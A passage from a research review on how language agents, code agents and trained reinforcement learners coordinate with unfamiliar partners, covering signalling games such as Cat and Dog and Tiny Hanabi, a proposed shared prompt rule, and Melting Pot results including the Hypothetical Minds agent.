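| Narrow Tunnel | Swap ends through a gap with room for one | −11.5 | −21.8 |
| Matrix Game | Pick a matching row and column in a large table | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Permuted Levers | Find the same lever in ten rounds, with different numberings | 4.6 | 5.5 |

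Code agents have much the same weakness as self-play learners. One model writes the programs for both players, so a private signalling code does no harm until someone else's program replaces one of them. In Cat and Dog, the average score then fell from 9.75 to slightly below zero.

In Ad-Hoc Conventions, Alice has to tell Bob whether the correct lever is blue or red by showing a square or a circle, and the models' programs did this in reasonable but conflicting ways. Grok 4.1 Fast followed the order in the prompt, which listed square before circle and blue before red, so a square meant blue. Gemini 3 Pro sorted the words alphabetically, so a circle meant blue. DeepSeek V3.2 had Alice reveal the first lever and then use a square for "same as last time" and a circle for "changed". Grok and Gemini each gave reasons why a partner was likely to choose the same scheme, while DeepSeek argued only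 that its scheme left little ambiguity. A pair that revealed the lever in every round would have scored 50, about twice what programs from different models scored together.

Pairing programs only from repeated runs of one model would have hidden this problem. Gemini 3 Pro's separately written programs scored a perfect 100 with one another, as did Grok 4.1 Fast's, but with other models' programs, Gemini's averaged −5.9 and Grok's 9.6. In Yokai, learners from different implementations cooperated as well as learners from different seeds. That result doesn't carry over to language agents, because separate runs of one model share its biases.

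In Narrow Tunnel, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a program in which the player heading right gives way, and GPT-5.2 wrote one in which that player goes first. If Claude's program heads left and GPT's heads right, both try to enter the gap at once and neither can move. If they swap directions, both wait. Hayler and colleagues compare this to a video of two Waymo cars hesitating at a narrow passage, each yielding to the other.

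The tests of text agents in the nine games are narrower. Only Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 were tested, each paired with a copy of itself, so the results show whether an agent can coordinate with itself but are little evidence about how it would do with strangers. Hayler and colleagues conclude that both had high failure rates in seven of the nine games. That standard is severe, since it counts Ad-Hoc Conventions as a failure for Grok, where it failed in 4% of games and averaged 95.8 points out of 100. GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7, and both did far better than the safe 50. Over ten rounds, a pair can see what a signal turned out to mean and keep using it that way, so agents with a poor prior for one round can still be good at in-context adaptation. The test doesn't show whether two different models would adapt to each other as well.

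### When word meanings help

Sometimes a signal has an obvious meaning even though nothing in the rules gives it one. *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the game Hint-Guess to test this. Two players each hold five face-up cards, each with a number from 1 to 3 and a letter from A to C. The hinter learns which of the guesser's cards is the target and shows the guesser one of its own cards. The team earns a point if the guesser picks a card that matches the target.

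Human hinters show the target card if they have it, or else a similar one. Guessers also consider what the hinter would have shown for a different target. Suppose the hinter holds 1B and 3C, and the guesser holds 1B and 2A. If the target were 1B, the hinter would show 1B, so a hinter who shows 3C must mean 2A, although those cards have nothing in common. Ten students who played without feedback scored 0.75 with one another, compared with 0.28 for choosing at random.

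The game was surprisingly hard for trained learners. Ordinary self-play networks scored 0.85 with the partner they trained with but only 0.27 with partners from other runs. Other-Play raised the cross-play score only to 0.35. Off-Belief Learning stayed at chance, because showing a card reveals nothing under the rules and the method ignores any meaning partners might add. Such networks also have no way to recognize that the card 1B on the table is related to the action "show 1B".

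Ma and colleagues got better results with a network that receives the features of each possible action along with the cards. In some training runs the agents learned to match similar cards, and in the others they learned to match cards that were as different as possible. Agents in the first group scored 0.77 both with one another and with hints from the students. But the two groups scored almost nothing together, so the cross-play score over all runs was 0.37. The network could learn to use similarity, but it could not learn from the game that people match similar things.

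Language agents have learned from text how people give hints. In Hayler and colleagues' study, text agents matched the human score without training when their partners were different models. In a closer test of four models, all four gave the hint a person would give in the three simpler kinds of situation. In the hardest kind, they did so 94% of the time, with Grok 4.1 Fast lowest at 75%. This is strong evidence that human text can supply a useful prior for playing with strangers, though each model played only 12 games in each kind of situation.

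The models could still go wrong by overcomplicating a simple hint. In one game the target was 1B and the hinter showed its own 1B. GPT-5.4, as guesser, worked out an elaborate code that could distinguish four of the five possible targets, and under that code it picked 1A. Code agents routinely made this kind of mistake. They sorted both hands and matched cards by position, and scored poorly with other models' programs.

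In Tiny Hanabi, two players each get a card numbered 1 or 2. The first player chooses A, B or C, and the second sees that choice before choosing. The team's score depends on both cards and both choices. Players who always choose the middle action earn 8 points without communicating, while players who use the first move to signal a card can earn 10 every time. *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used the game as a first check of its training method.

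In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, Hayler and colleagues changed the scores so that two opposite codes work equally well. Like Cat and Dog, the game has a safe option and two conventions that clash. The safe option scores 8, while a code scores 10 when it works and 0 when it doesn't, so a pair using a code must succeed in more than 80% of games to do better. Programs from different models averaged 9.53, because nearly all of them let A stand for card 1 and C for card 2. Trained zero-shot methods, which can't use the order of the alphabet, would be expected to settle for 8. Text agents playing with their own copies averaged slightly less than the safe score, with 7.80 for Grok 4.1 Fast and 7.88 for GPT-5.2.

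### When word meanings hurt

In the original Tiny Hanabi, one code is better than all the others, and in that code A stands for card 2. A learner that looks only at the scores can find it. Some language models did, but others followed the alphabet, using A for card 1, and got a lower return. When programs from different models played together, they averaged 6.48, below the safe return of 8. The models did worse in this game than in the one with two best codes, because only here did the alphabet and the scores favour different codes.

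The Semantic Selection game reduces this conflict to one choice. Both players pick a lever. One lever pays 1.01, slightly more than any other, and a different lever has a big red arrow on it. Either choice would have been fine if every model had made it, but Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six of its runs, Gemini 3 Pro chose the highest-paying lever every time, and other models switched between the two.

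Changing the wording of Cat and Dog also changed how models played, though the scores stayed the same. When the signals were a red and a blue light instead of "on" and "off", the GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed it less often. With the rules in German, Qwen3-14B was even more likely to end the game as Alice.

Translation also disrupts the rule many code agents relied on, which was to match words in order. They put cat before dog and "on" before "off", so a lit bulb meant cat. Other programs treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, so an unlit bulb meant cat, which is also the result of strict alphabetical order. In German, *Hund* comes before *Katze*, so an agent that sorts the German words could reach the opposite convention from one that sorts the English words.

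### What trained zero-shot learners do in the same games

In Cat and Dog, the Off-Belief learners that Hu and colleagues trained always earned the safe 5, clearly more than most of the language agents. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) showed that ordinary self-play can sometimes do as well with one change, a large bonus for keeping the learner's choices random. This stops the learner from committing to one of two equivalent signals. After training, the agent always takes its most probable action.

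They proved that, in an idealised form of training, every run ends at the same policy if the weight on this bonus, α, is large enough. In that policy, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the return the learner expects from that action.

The method doesn't always find the best policy for playing with strangers. In a version of Cat and Dog with a 3-point penalty for removing the wall and 1 point for Bob if he declines to guess, learners removed the wall and scored 7. When the penalty was 8, the best possible score without a convention was 2, but the learners ended the game for 1. This happened because, under the formula at α = 8.3, the value that worked with the smaller penalty, Bob names the right animal only about 70% of the time during training, even when he can see it. Showing him the animal is then worth about 6.6 points, which is more than the 3-point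 penalty but less than the 8-point one.

In full-size Hanabi, two-player teams of agents trained with this method from different seeds averaged 24.45, higher than the score for Off-Belief Learning. Hayler and colleagues compared language agents with agents trained this way in a smaller Hanabi with three colours, three ranks, three hint tokens and one life. The maximum score is 9, and one wrong card reduces the score to zero. The trained agents averaged 7.7, and the language agents scored well below that.

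Most of the language agents' failures came from assuming a convention that their partner didn't follow. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro wanted GPT-5.2 to play a new red 1, so it pointed out all the 1s in GPT-5.2's hand, including an old yellow 1 that was no longer useful. GPT-5.2 assumed that a partner would only point out cards worth playing, a convention that human players call the Good Touch Principle. It played the older card and the team lost everything. This is some evidence on the question that the tests in full-size Hanabi left open. At least one model uses human conventions, but models don't apply them consistently enough to rely on one another.

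Language agents did better than reinforcement learners in a signalling game that needs no convention. Bob has a lever that releases either a tiger or a trampoline, and only Alice can see which. She can jump, and Bob sees whether she does before he decides whether to pull. A sensible Alice jumps only if there is a trampoline, so Bob can infer from a jump that he should pull. Two common reinforcement learning algorithms usually get stuck with an Alice who never jumps and a Bob who never pulls, because the better plan works only if both change together. Several language models wrote programs that solved the game, because they could reason about both players at once.

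### A shared rule against arbitrary conventions

Hayler and colleagues propose a coordination-friendly definition, a short text that every developer adds to the prompt. It is a written equivalent of a shared training method such as Other-Play. The first version told agents to avoid a signalling convention if a different one would work equally well, and to avoid assigning roles that the two players could swap.

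In Cat and Dog, this worked for every pairing of text agents, with Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 earning exactly 5 in all 16 combinations. Showing the agents successful play from three other games helped less reliably. The average for pairs of different models rose from 2.9 to 4.8, but some pairs still lost points, and with only five games per pair the improvement could be due to chance.

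The rule had a high cost elsewhere. These are the average scores of two text agents with their own copies:

| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast | With the rule | GPT-5.2 | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | −0.75 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 5.00 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 95.8 | 50.0 | 82.7 | 50.0 |
| The same with permuted signals | 82.0 | 49.6 | 77.0 | 49.9 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 7.38 | 8.22 | 8.92 | 7.64 |
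| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 7.80 | 7.78 | 7.88 | 7.20 |
| Brittle Bridge | −149.7 | −15.9 | −13.0 | −13.7 |
| Narrow Tunnel | −5.6 | −5.9 | −8.9 | −8.4 |
| Matrix Game | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Permuted Levers | 6.1 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 6.9 |

Hayler and colleagues emphasise that the rule lowered the rate of serious failures in six games for Grok 4.1 Fast and five for GPT-5.2. Those counts include both versions of Ad-Hoc Conventions, where the agents avoided failure by taking the safe option in almost every round and gave up between 27 and 46 points. The rule discouraged guesses about a stranger, but it also discouraged conventions that a pair works out during play, which are not such guesses. The researchers point out that Off-Belief Learning would have the same problem because it ignores what a partner's earlier moves were meant to convey.

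Brittle Bridge showed both effects. Without the rule, Grok 4.1 Fast sometimes let the bridge collapse, which carried a 1,000-point penalty. With the rule, the average score improved greatly, but the share of games counted as failures rose from 14% to 30% because each player waited for the other to step onto the bridge first.

For code agents paired with other models, the rule raised the average in Cat and Dog from −0.51 to 4.46 and led them to choose the highest-scoring lever in the Semantic Selection game. But it lowered the average in Tiny Hanabi Fixed from 9.53 to 7.10, because the models had agreed on the alphabetical code and the rule led some of them to abandon it.

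The researchers then automated the search for a better rule. GPT-5.4 proposed changes over 20 rounds, and the search kept those that helped Grok 4.1 Fast write compatible programs for Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge. The winning rule was a single sentence telling agents to prefer actions that make sense under several readings a partner might have, and to avoid those that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason. It did better than the handwritten rule when Grok 4.1 Fast played as a text agent with a copy of itself, and it gave modest gains when other models' programs played together. Neither rule improved scores in the small version of Hanabi.

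### Copies of one model in matching games

GPT-5.2 played worse in Cat and Dog when it knew its partner was a copy. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, told 13 models the same thing and found that many coordinated fairly well. Two copies received a table of payoffs and each chose an action once, without communicating. The games had between two and ten actions and included both pure coordination and conflicts of interest such as the prisoner's dilemma. The score was

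s = (a − N) / (O − N) if a is at least N, and (a − N) / (N − W) otherwise,

where a is the total payoff the pair achieved, O is the best possible total and W is the worst. N is the total at a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. A score of 0 therefore means the pair did as well as that equilibrium, and 1 means it got the best possible result.

Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven types of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four. Most of the 11 smaller open models made partial gains. Games with more actions weren't noticeably harder.

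"Beating Nash" is less impressive than it sounds, because the baseline, N, comes from the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. In one example, two players want to match but prefer different actions. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each gets the baseline payoff of 1.2. Two models that both chose A got 3 and 2, but that is also a Nash equilibrium. The study told models about their partner in every condition, so it can't show that knowing they were playing a copy caused the gains.

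The type of game probably explains most of the difference from Cat and Dog. When two copies need to choose the same action, they can read the same table, reason the same way and match. In Cat and Dog, the copies have different jobs. Alice has to vary her signal with the animal, and Bob has to reverse whatever mapping she used. Two copies that favour turning on the light are predictable but can't communicate anything. Sinishaw and colleagues found a similar weakness in games that reward players for choosing different actions. Several open models scored below −0.5 in those games, close to the worst possible result, though the two hosted models did much better.

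The models' gains in two-player games mostly disappeared in games between two teams of two or three copies each. With two actions, most models scored below the baseline in half of the six types of game. With three actions, nearly all the scores were negative. The only clear exceptions were DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B, which scored just 0.21 and 0.24 in games that pay out when enough players on each team choose a target action. In team games, a player must predict how several others will divide themselves among the actions, rather than predict one partner's choice. The researchers left Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna out of the team games because of the cost, so this result is known only for models of 14 billion parameters or fewer.

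## Melting Pot: inferring the strategies of scripted co-players

The signalling games mostly test an agent's prior. Melting Pot, a collection of longer multi-agent games from Google DeepMind, also tests in-context adaptation, because its co-players follow very different strategies. For example, one always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors, and another cooperates until someone cheats. In many of the games the players' interests conflict, so the right response to a stranger may be to exploit or punish it.

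### Focal players and held-out bots

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) builds each test, called a scenario, from a substrate and a background population. The substrate is the game, with its map, objects and rules. The background population is a set of agents, called bots, that the agents under test never meet in training.

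The agents under test form the focal population. They can practise in the substrate for as long as their developer likes, and then play in scenarios where bots fill some of the places. Their score is the focal per-capita return,

R_focal = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_m) / m,

where m is the number of focal players and each R is one focal player's total reward. The bots' rewards don't count. The test draws each focal player at random from the population, so the players can't rely on a division of labour that they fixed in training.

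In resident mode, focal players outnumber bots, and the scenario usually tests whether the focal players keep cooperating when a few strangers are present. In visitor mode, bots outnumber focal players, who may need to notice and follow the bots' conventions. For example, in Allelopathic Harvest, 16 players eat berries of three colours and can replant unripe ones in a different colour. A berry ripens three times as fast when all 348 plants are the same colour as when the colours are evenly split, but some players earn more from red berries and others from green. One resident scenario has 14 focal players and two bots. In one visitor scenario, four focal players who prefer red join 12 bots that plant green, and have to go along with green.

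Most bots are reinforcement learners that DeepMind's researchers trained with special rewards, such as a reward for collecting only rock. Bots with more complicated behaviour use a short script to switch between several trained behaviours. One bot in Clean Up, a game about a shared river, cleans only when other players are cleaning.

### Trained populations with unfamiliar bots

Leibo and colleagues trained three types of learner in 21 substrates, for a billion steps each. They also trained prosocial versions, which shared their rewards during training. In Stag Hunt, where hunting the larger prey pays off only if the other player joins in, two of the prosocial learners did about as well in training as the selfish versions, but with the bots they scored closer to random play. They had only learned to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. In Clean Up, however, only prosocial learners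 did clearly better than random.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the collection to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. The trained populations scored close to random in several groups of games, including Running With Scissors, a version of rock-paper-scissors, and Collaborative Cooking, a relative of Overcooked. When paired with a skilled cook, an agent that acted at random did better than any trained agent because it stayed out of the cook's way. Agapiou and colleagues note that they did not tune the learners carefully, so these scores reflect standard methods rather than the best that training can do.

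*RPM* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) improved on the standard methods by exposing learners to partners of varying skill. Its method, ranked policy memory, saves copies of the agents throughout training and groups them by the return they earned. At the start of some training games, the program picks a return level at random for each player and loads a saved policy from that level. The current agents then learn from the games these mixed groups play. Like Fictitious Co-Play, the method uses earlier versions of the agents.

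Sorting the memory into levels matters because it fills up with weak early policies. In one substrate it held over 600 of them, so a random draw from the whole memory would rarely produce a skilled player. In a test scenario from Pure Coordination, where players score by choosing the same colour, the method earned 0.76 with the levels and 0.22 without them. The relative difference was much smaller in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it earned 10.56 with the levels and 9.78 without them.

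Qiu and colleagues report an average gain of about 402% over MAPPO, a strong multi-agent learning method, across six scenarios. MAPPO did badly in several of these, and a small gain over a very low score can be large in percentage terms. The test also used only one scenario per substrate. Still, the result shows that trained learners could exceed the scores from 2021 and 2022.

### The 2023 contest

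*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a competition in which 23 teams reached the final evaluation. The organisers tested the teams' agents in 51 new scenarios from four substrates. Eight teams beat the best baseline from 2022. The winner's developers wrote separate rules for each substrate and used a search algorithm to find paths around the map, rather than using a trained learner.

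A high score didn't necessarily mean that an agent cooperated well with strangers. Many of the top teams' agents earned a lot for themselves while the bots did poorly. In one game, two focal agents removed the only bot from play and then shared its territory.

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used labels for the social skills each scenario required to estimate how likely each entry was to have each skill. The high-scoring entries did especially well in scenarios that required none of the skills. Some lower-scoring entries were better at following conventions and at reciprocity, meaning returning cooperation for cooperation. The estimates are rough because few scenarios required some of the skills, but the result is a reason to look at individual scenarios before treating a good average as evidence of adaptation. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based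 Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) covers the successor contest, which also emphasized unfamiliar partners but used language agents.

### How Hypothetical Minds models a co-player

*Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) tests a language agent of the same name in four Melting Pot substrates. The agent uses GPT-4 to describe a co-player's strategy in words, then tests the description by predicting what the co-player will do. It learns about co-players only through in-context adaptation.

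The method is easiest to follow in Running With Scissors. Each player starts with one rock, one paper and one scissors, and walks around the map collecting more. When one player hits the other with a beam, the game compares their collections. The first player receives

r = v₁ᵀ A v₂,

where v₁ and v₂ list the share of each item in the two collections, and A pays 10 for a win, −10 for a loss and 0 for a tie. The other player's reward is −r. For example, a player with five papers, one rock and one scissors takes 3.27 points from a player with five rocks, one paper and one scissors. Players can't see each other's collections.

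After each encounter, GPT-4 uses its own collection and reward to infer what the co-player probably had. The scaffold compares this with the earlier predictions and updates each hypothesis's score. GPT-4 then writes a new hypothesis, or improves an old one, and predicts the co-player's next move under the newest hypothesis and up to five of the best earlier ones. It chooses a collection to beat the predicted move. Another prompt divides this plan into subgoals, such as going to a particular item, and ordinary code finds the route.

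The score V of a hypothesis starts at 0 and changes after every prediction by the rule

V ← V + α(r − V),

where r is now 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, and α is 0.3. When V reaches 0.7, the scaffold treats the hypothesis as validated and uses it for planning until V falls below 0.7 again. Before that, the agent acts on its newest hypothesis.

Suppose the co-player is a bot that always plays whatever beats the agent's previous move. The agent plays rock in the first encounter, then forms the correct hypothesis and acts on it. The table compares this hypothesis with the alternative that the bot always plays paper.

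| Encounter | Agent's previous move | Bot's move | V, "beats my last move" | V, "always plays paper" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Rock | Paper | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | Scissors | Rock | 0.51 | −0.09 |
| 4 | Paper | Scissors | 0.66 | −0.36 |
| 5 | Rock | Paper | 0.76 | 0.05 |

In the second encounter, both hypotheses predict paper, and V rises by the same amount for both. The bot then plays rock, which only the correct hypothesis predicted. After n correct predictions in a row, V is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, so a hypothesis needs four in a row to be validated. The scaffold then stops generating hypotheses, and each update takes two calls to the model instead of eight.

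A single wrong prediction always cancels a hypothesis's validation, since even a perfect score of 1 would drop to 0.4. This helps with bots that change strategy partway through a game, but it also means the method suits predictable co-players. If a hypothesis is right with probability p, its long-run average score is 2p − 1, which reaches 0.7 only when p is at least 0.85. Against a person who varies their moves unpredictably, even the best hypothesis might never stay validated for long.

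### Results in 30 scenarios

Cross and colleagues compared the agent with two trained learners, PPO and OPRE. They used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a population of separate agents together. OPRE (Options as Responses) learns several ways to play and chooses among them based on what it sees other players do. They also tested three simpler language agents. ReAct reasons in writing before choosing its subgoals, Reflexion also reviews how its last plan went, and PlanReAct first writes a general strategy. The table gives each agent's average return over the scenarios in each substrate. The Arena version of Running With Scissors has one focal player and seven bots, while the other games have one of each.

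| Substrate | Scenarios | Hypothetical Minds | Best other language agent | PPO | OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running With Scissors | 9 | 44.9 | 16.7 | −0.9 | 0.0 |
| Running With Scissors, Arena | 8 | 14.3 | 2.7 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Collaborative Cooking | 3 | 518 | 384 | 110 | 40 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 10 | 40.8 | 39.2 | 16.4 | 48.8 |

In two-player Running With Scissors, the trained learners never did much better than break even, even against a bot that always played rock. Hypothetical Minds earned 50.5 points from that bot and 23.2 from the one that always countered its last move. In the Arena it beat both trained learners in six of the eight scenarios. One of its two losses came partly from a single very bad game, and because each agent played only five games per scenario, one such game could easily change the result.

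The cooking scenarios use one divided kitchen. One side is closer to the tomatoes and the other to the serving point, so two cooks work best if they specialise. The three partners are a skilled cook, a version of that cook from partway through training, and a bot that never moves.

| Partner | Hypothetical Minds | PlanReAct | Reflexion | ReAct | PPO | OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 628 | 403 | 293 | 225 | 244 | 22 |
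| Partly trained | 499 | 456 | 403 | 254 | 86 | 37 |
| Motionless | 427 | 293 | 398 | 384 | 0 | 62 |

PPO agents had learned to do only their share of the work, and earned nothing when the partner did not do the rest. Hypothetical Minds lost about a third of its score but kept cooking. The simpler language agents also kept cooking, and ReAct scored higher with the motionless partner than with the skilled one. This suggests that cooking alone didn't require a good model of the partner. Hypothetical Minds outperformed the other language agents most clearly with the skilled partner, where there was more to gain from coordinating.

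In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players collect items that stand for cooperation or defection. Two cooperators receive 3 points each and two defectors 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner nothing. OPRE scored higher than Hypothetical Minds with eight of the ten partners, though by less than two points with two of them. Hypothetical Minds earned 52.5 to OPRE's 37.4 with tit-for-tat, a bot that repeats its partner's last choice. It cooperated fairly consistently and sometimes forgave a defection, which prevented long cycles of retaliation. It also outscored OPRE with a bot that defects until its partner punishes it and then plays tit-for-tat.

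OPRE's lead doesn't seem to come from understanding its partners better. It earned 102.5 points with a bot that normally cooperated, but between 34.5 and 38.7 with six others, whether they always defected, retaliated permanently or played tit-for-tat. We would expect roughly this pattern from an agent that nearly always defects. Cross and colleagues suggest that OPRE also collected items more efficiently, while their language agent often crossed the map for items it could have found nearby. The scores with the bot that always defected fit this explanation. The best response to that bot is to defect too, yet OPRE earned 34.5 points and the language agent 21.9, probably because OPRE had more encounters.

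Hypothetical Minds beat both trained learners in 20 of the 30 scenarios. The paper claims in its list of contributions that Hypothetical Minds did significantly better than the language-agent and reinforcement-learning baselines in every environment. Elsewhere the paper claims an advantage over the trained learners in three of four environments, and the scores support only this narrower claim.

### Rules, text and a path planner

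The trained learners started with far less information than the language agent. Under the Melting Pot protocol, agents have to discover the rules by playing, and these learners saw the game as pixels. The language agent's prompt contained the rules, the payoffs and practical advice, such as collecting at least five items of one kind before an encounter. Code converted the images into lists of objects and coordinates for it, using reference pictures that people had labelled. A path-finding algorithm moved the agent and avoided picking up the wrong items where possible. In the kitchen, more code labelled what the partner was doing.

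The prompts give strong hints about the co-players' strategies without identifying the bot, although Cross and colleagues say the prompts give no knowledge of which strategies the co-players may follow. In Running With Scissors, the model reads that its opponent is an algorithm and may choose the same item every time. The prompts also include an example hypothesis about an opponent that always plays scissors. In eight of the game's 17 scenarios, each bot does keep to a single item.

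The trained learners had the advantage of practice in each substrate, though OPRE trained for a billion steps and PPO for 100 million. Cross and colleagues took the OPRE scores from *Melting Pot 2.0*, which had not tuned its learners carefully. They did not test ranked policy memory, which had already done better than OPRE in scenarios from six other substrates. Trained methods have also developed since. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025), for example, trains a learner to model other agents in five Melting Pot scenarios and tests it in a sixth.

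Agapiou and colleagues trained exploiters, which are learners that practise directly against the bots in one scenario. In five of the two-player Running With Scissors scenarios, one type of exploiter did no better than random, but an exploiter that used OPRE did well. OPRE can therefore learn to beat these bots if it practises against them. Training with its own population did not teach OPRE to work out a new opponent's strategy during a game, so the comparison with Hypothetical Minds does provide some evidence about adaptation.

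The cooking results are weaker evidence, because even an exploiter that practised with the motionless partner for a billion steps did no better than random. The difficulty seems to be learning to make a whole soup alone when the only reward comes at the end. PPO's score of zero may therefore reflect a failure to learn the recipe more than a difficulty with unfamiliar partners. The language agent could read the recipe in its prompt.

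The study also didn't compare the agent with a simple hand-written program that had the same map information and path planner. Such a program could counter each bot's last move, which would be enough to beat any bot that never changes its move. The same rule would only break even against the bot that counters the agent's last move, so that scenario is a better test of inference. The contest winner shows how well rules and path-finding can do in Melting Pot without a language model.

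### The model's prior and the hypothesis scoring

The comparison with the simpler language agents is much fairer because they had the same text observations, action functions and path planner as Hypothetical Minds. In two-player Running With Scissors, these agents averaged between 8 and 17 points, compared with about zero for the trained learners. Knowledge of the rules, a planner and GPT-4's ordinary reasoning therefore brought some success. The hypothesis component of Hypothetical Minds accounts for most of the remaining rise to 44.9.

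Cross and colleagues then removed pieces of that part. In one version, they asked GPT-4 for a hypothesis, a prediction and a counter-move in separate steps, but did not score or keep the hypotheses. GPT-4 sometimes found the right strategy from its prior, but not consistently. Scoring the hypotheses improved the results, and letting GPT-4 revise the best ones helped further, particularly against the bot that counters the agent's last move. Most of the gain came from keeping any earlier hypotheses at all, and keeping more than three made little difference.

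The scoring can't make up for a model that rarely proposes the right hypothesis. With the same scaffold, GPT-3.5 did much worse than GPT-4 in every game. Llama 3 70B, an open model, fell between them in two-player Running With Scissors and cooking, but did worse than GPT-3.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Another version still scored hypotheses but dropped the prompts that guide GPT-4 through reasoning about the opponent. It coped with bots that adapt but struggled with fixed ones, and wrote vague advice about staying flexible even against a bot that always played rock. This version also scored hypotheses by the rewards they led to instead of by correct predictions, so the results don't isolate the effect of the prompts.

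The benefit of scoring hypotheses depends on the game. Against the bot that counters the agent's last move, PlanReAct, which doesn't score hypotheses, earned 21.1 points, only 2.1 fewer than Hypothetical Minds and well within the margin of error. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all four language agents averaged between 37.7 and 40.8. In cooking, Hypothetical Minds also reviewed its failed plans, as Reflexion does, so its advantage over PlanReAct may not come from modelling the partner. Cross and colleagues removed individual components only in two-player Running With Scissors, so their results for the other games don't show which component helped.

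### Later models and simpler games

The GPT-4 version in these tests dates from November 2023, so its scores are poor evidence of what current models can do. Current models may not share the weak spatial reasoning that Cross and colleagues blame for the wasted walking. Later studies of the same ability have used games without a map, which makes it easier to tell whether an agent fails to infer its opponent's strategy or fails to act on that inference. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025) adapted the Hypothetical Minds scaffold to ordinary rock-paper-scissors against simple algorithms.

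An agent can predict its opponent correctly and still play badly. *Position* (2024) describes an experiment in which common open models faced an opponent that played rock 100 times in a row. The models soon predicted that it would play rock again, yet they chose rock, paper and scissors about equally often. Hypothetical Minds avoids this error by prompting GPT-4 for a prediction and a counter-move together, so part of its success may come from making GPT-4 act on its predictions.

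A newer model facing a harder opponent struggled mainly to infer what the opponent believed. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 in a repeated game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. Some of the computer opponents kept estimating what the model would do next, so the model had to track a changing belief. GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 96.3% of 54 decisions when it was told the opponent's actual belief, compared with 66.7% when it wasn't. In a separate test, when it had to infer that belief from the history of play, its error was more than twice that of always answering 50%.

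Asking GPT-5.4 to describe the opponent's strategy and predict its next action before choosing its own gave mixed results in live games. Against one of the more sophisticated opponents, GPT-5.4 scored 9.0 points more per 50-round match as the hider with this prompt. As the seeker it gained 1.7 points, which could be due to chance. Stronger models may still benefit from a scaffold that makes them reason about others, but Xie and colleagues did not test one that, like Hypothetical Minds, scores competing hypotheses.

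Another problem with repeating the Melting Pot tests today is that current models may have read about the games. *Melting Pot 2.0* describes the bots in each scenario and often the best way to play against them, and the prompts in *Hypothetical Minds* name the games. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) asked 12 models to describe Clean Up. All eight open models reported no familiarity with it, but some of the commercial models gave details of the Melting Pot version, including how many steps a player is out of action after a hit. A fair test of adaptation would therefore need new bots with unpublished strategies.

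## Clean Up and Commons Harvest with teams of different language models

Most Melting Pot bots follow strategies that DeepMind fixed in advance, so an agent that works out a bot's strategy can usually keep relying on it. Co-players that are language agents also learn during play, and each agent's behaviour changes the conditions for the others. Several studies test language agents in two Melting Pot games about a shared resource.

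In Clean Up, players earn points by eating apples in an orchard, where apples grow only while a nearby river is clean enough. Waste keeps building up in the river, so somebody has to leave the orchard to clean it, which earns that player nothing directly but helps everyone. In Commons Harvest, players also eat apples, but an eaten apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby, and it grows back faster the more there are. If players eat every apple in a patch, the patch never recovers. Each player gains by eating now, but the group does better if everyone leaves some apples. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) classes Clean Up as a public goods dilemma, where individuals give something up to provide a shared resource, and a Harvest game of this kind as a commons dilemma, where individuals gain by depleting one.

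### Conditions for a sequential social dilemma

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, gave a definition for two players. Take one cooperative policy and one defecting policy, and measure a player's average return over the whole game. Call it R if both players cooperate, P if both defect, S if the player cooperates while the other defects, and T if it defects while the other cooperates. The game is a sequential social dilemma if, from some starting state,

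R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S.

The first two conditions make mutual cooperation better than mutual defection and better than being exploited. The third makes it better than taking turns exploiting each other. Greed (T > R) is a reason to defect against a cooperator, and fear (P > S) is a reason to defect against a defector.

The same inequalities define a dilemma in a one-move game such as the prisoner's dilemma, but there each player picks "cooperate" or "defect". In a game of many steps, cooperation is a property of a whole policy and comes in degrees, so researchers have to decide which policies count as cooperative. In Gathering, a game about collecting apples, Leibo and colleagues judged this by how often a player fired a beam that temporarily removes its rival.

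For N players, let C(x) be a cooperator's average return when x of the other players cooperate, and D(x) a defector's return in the same company. The conditions become

C(N − 1) > D(0), C(N − 1) > C(0), and D(x) > C(x) for small x (fear), large x (greed) or both.

### Hidden rules and notes between trials

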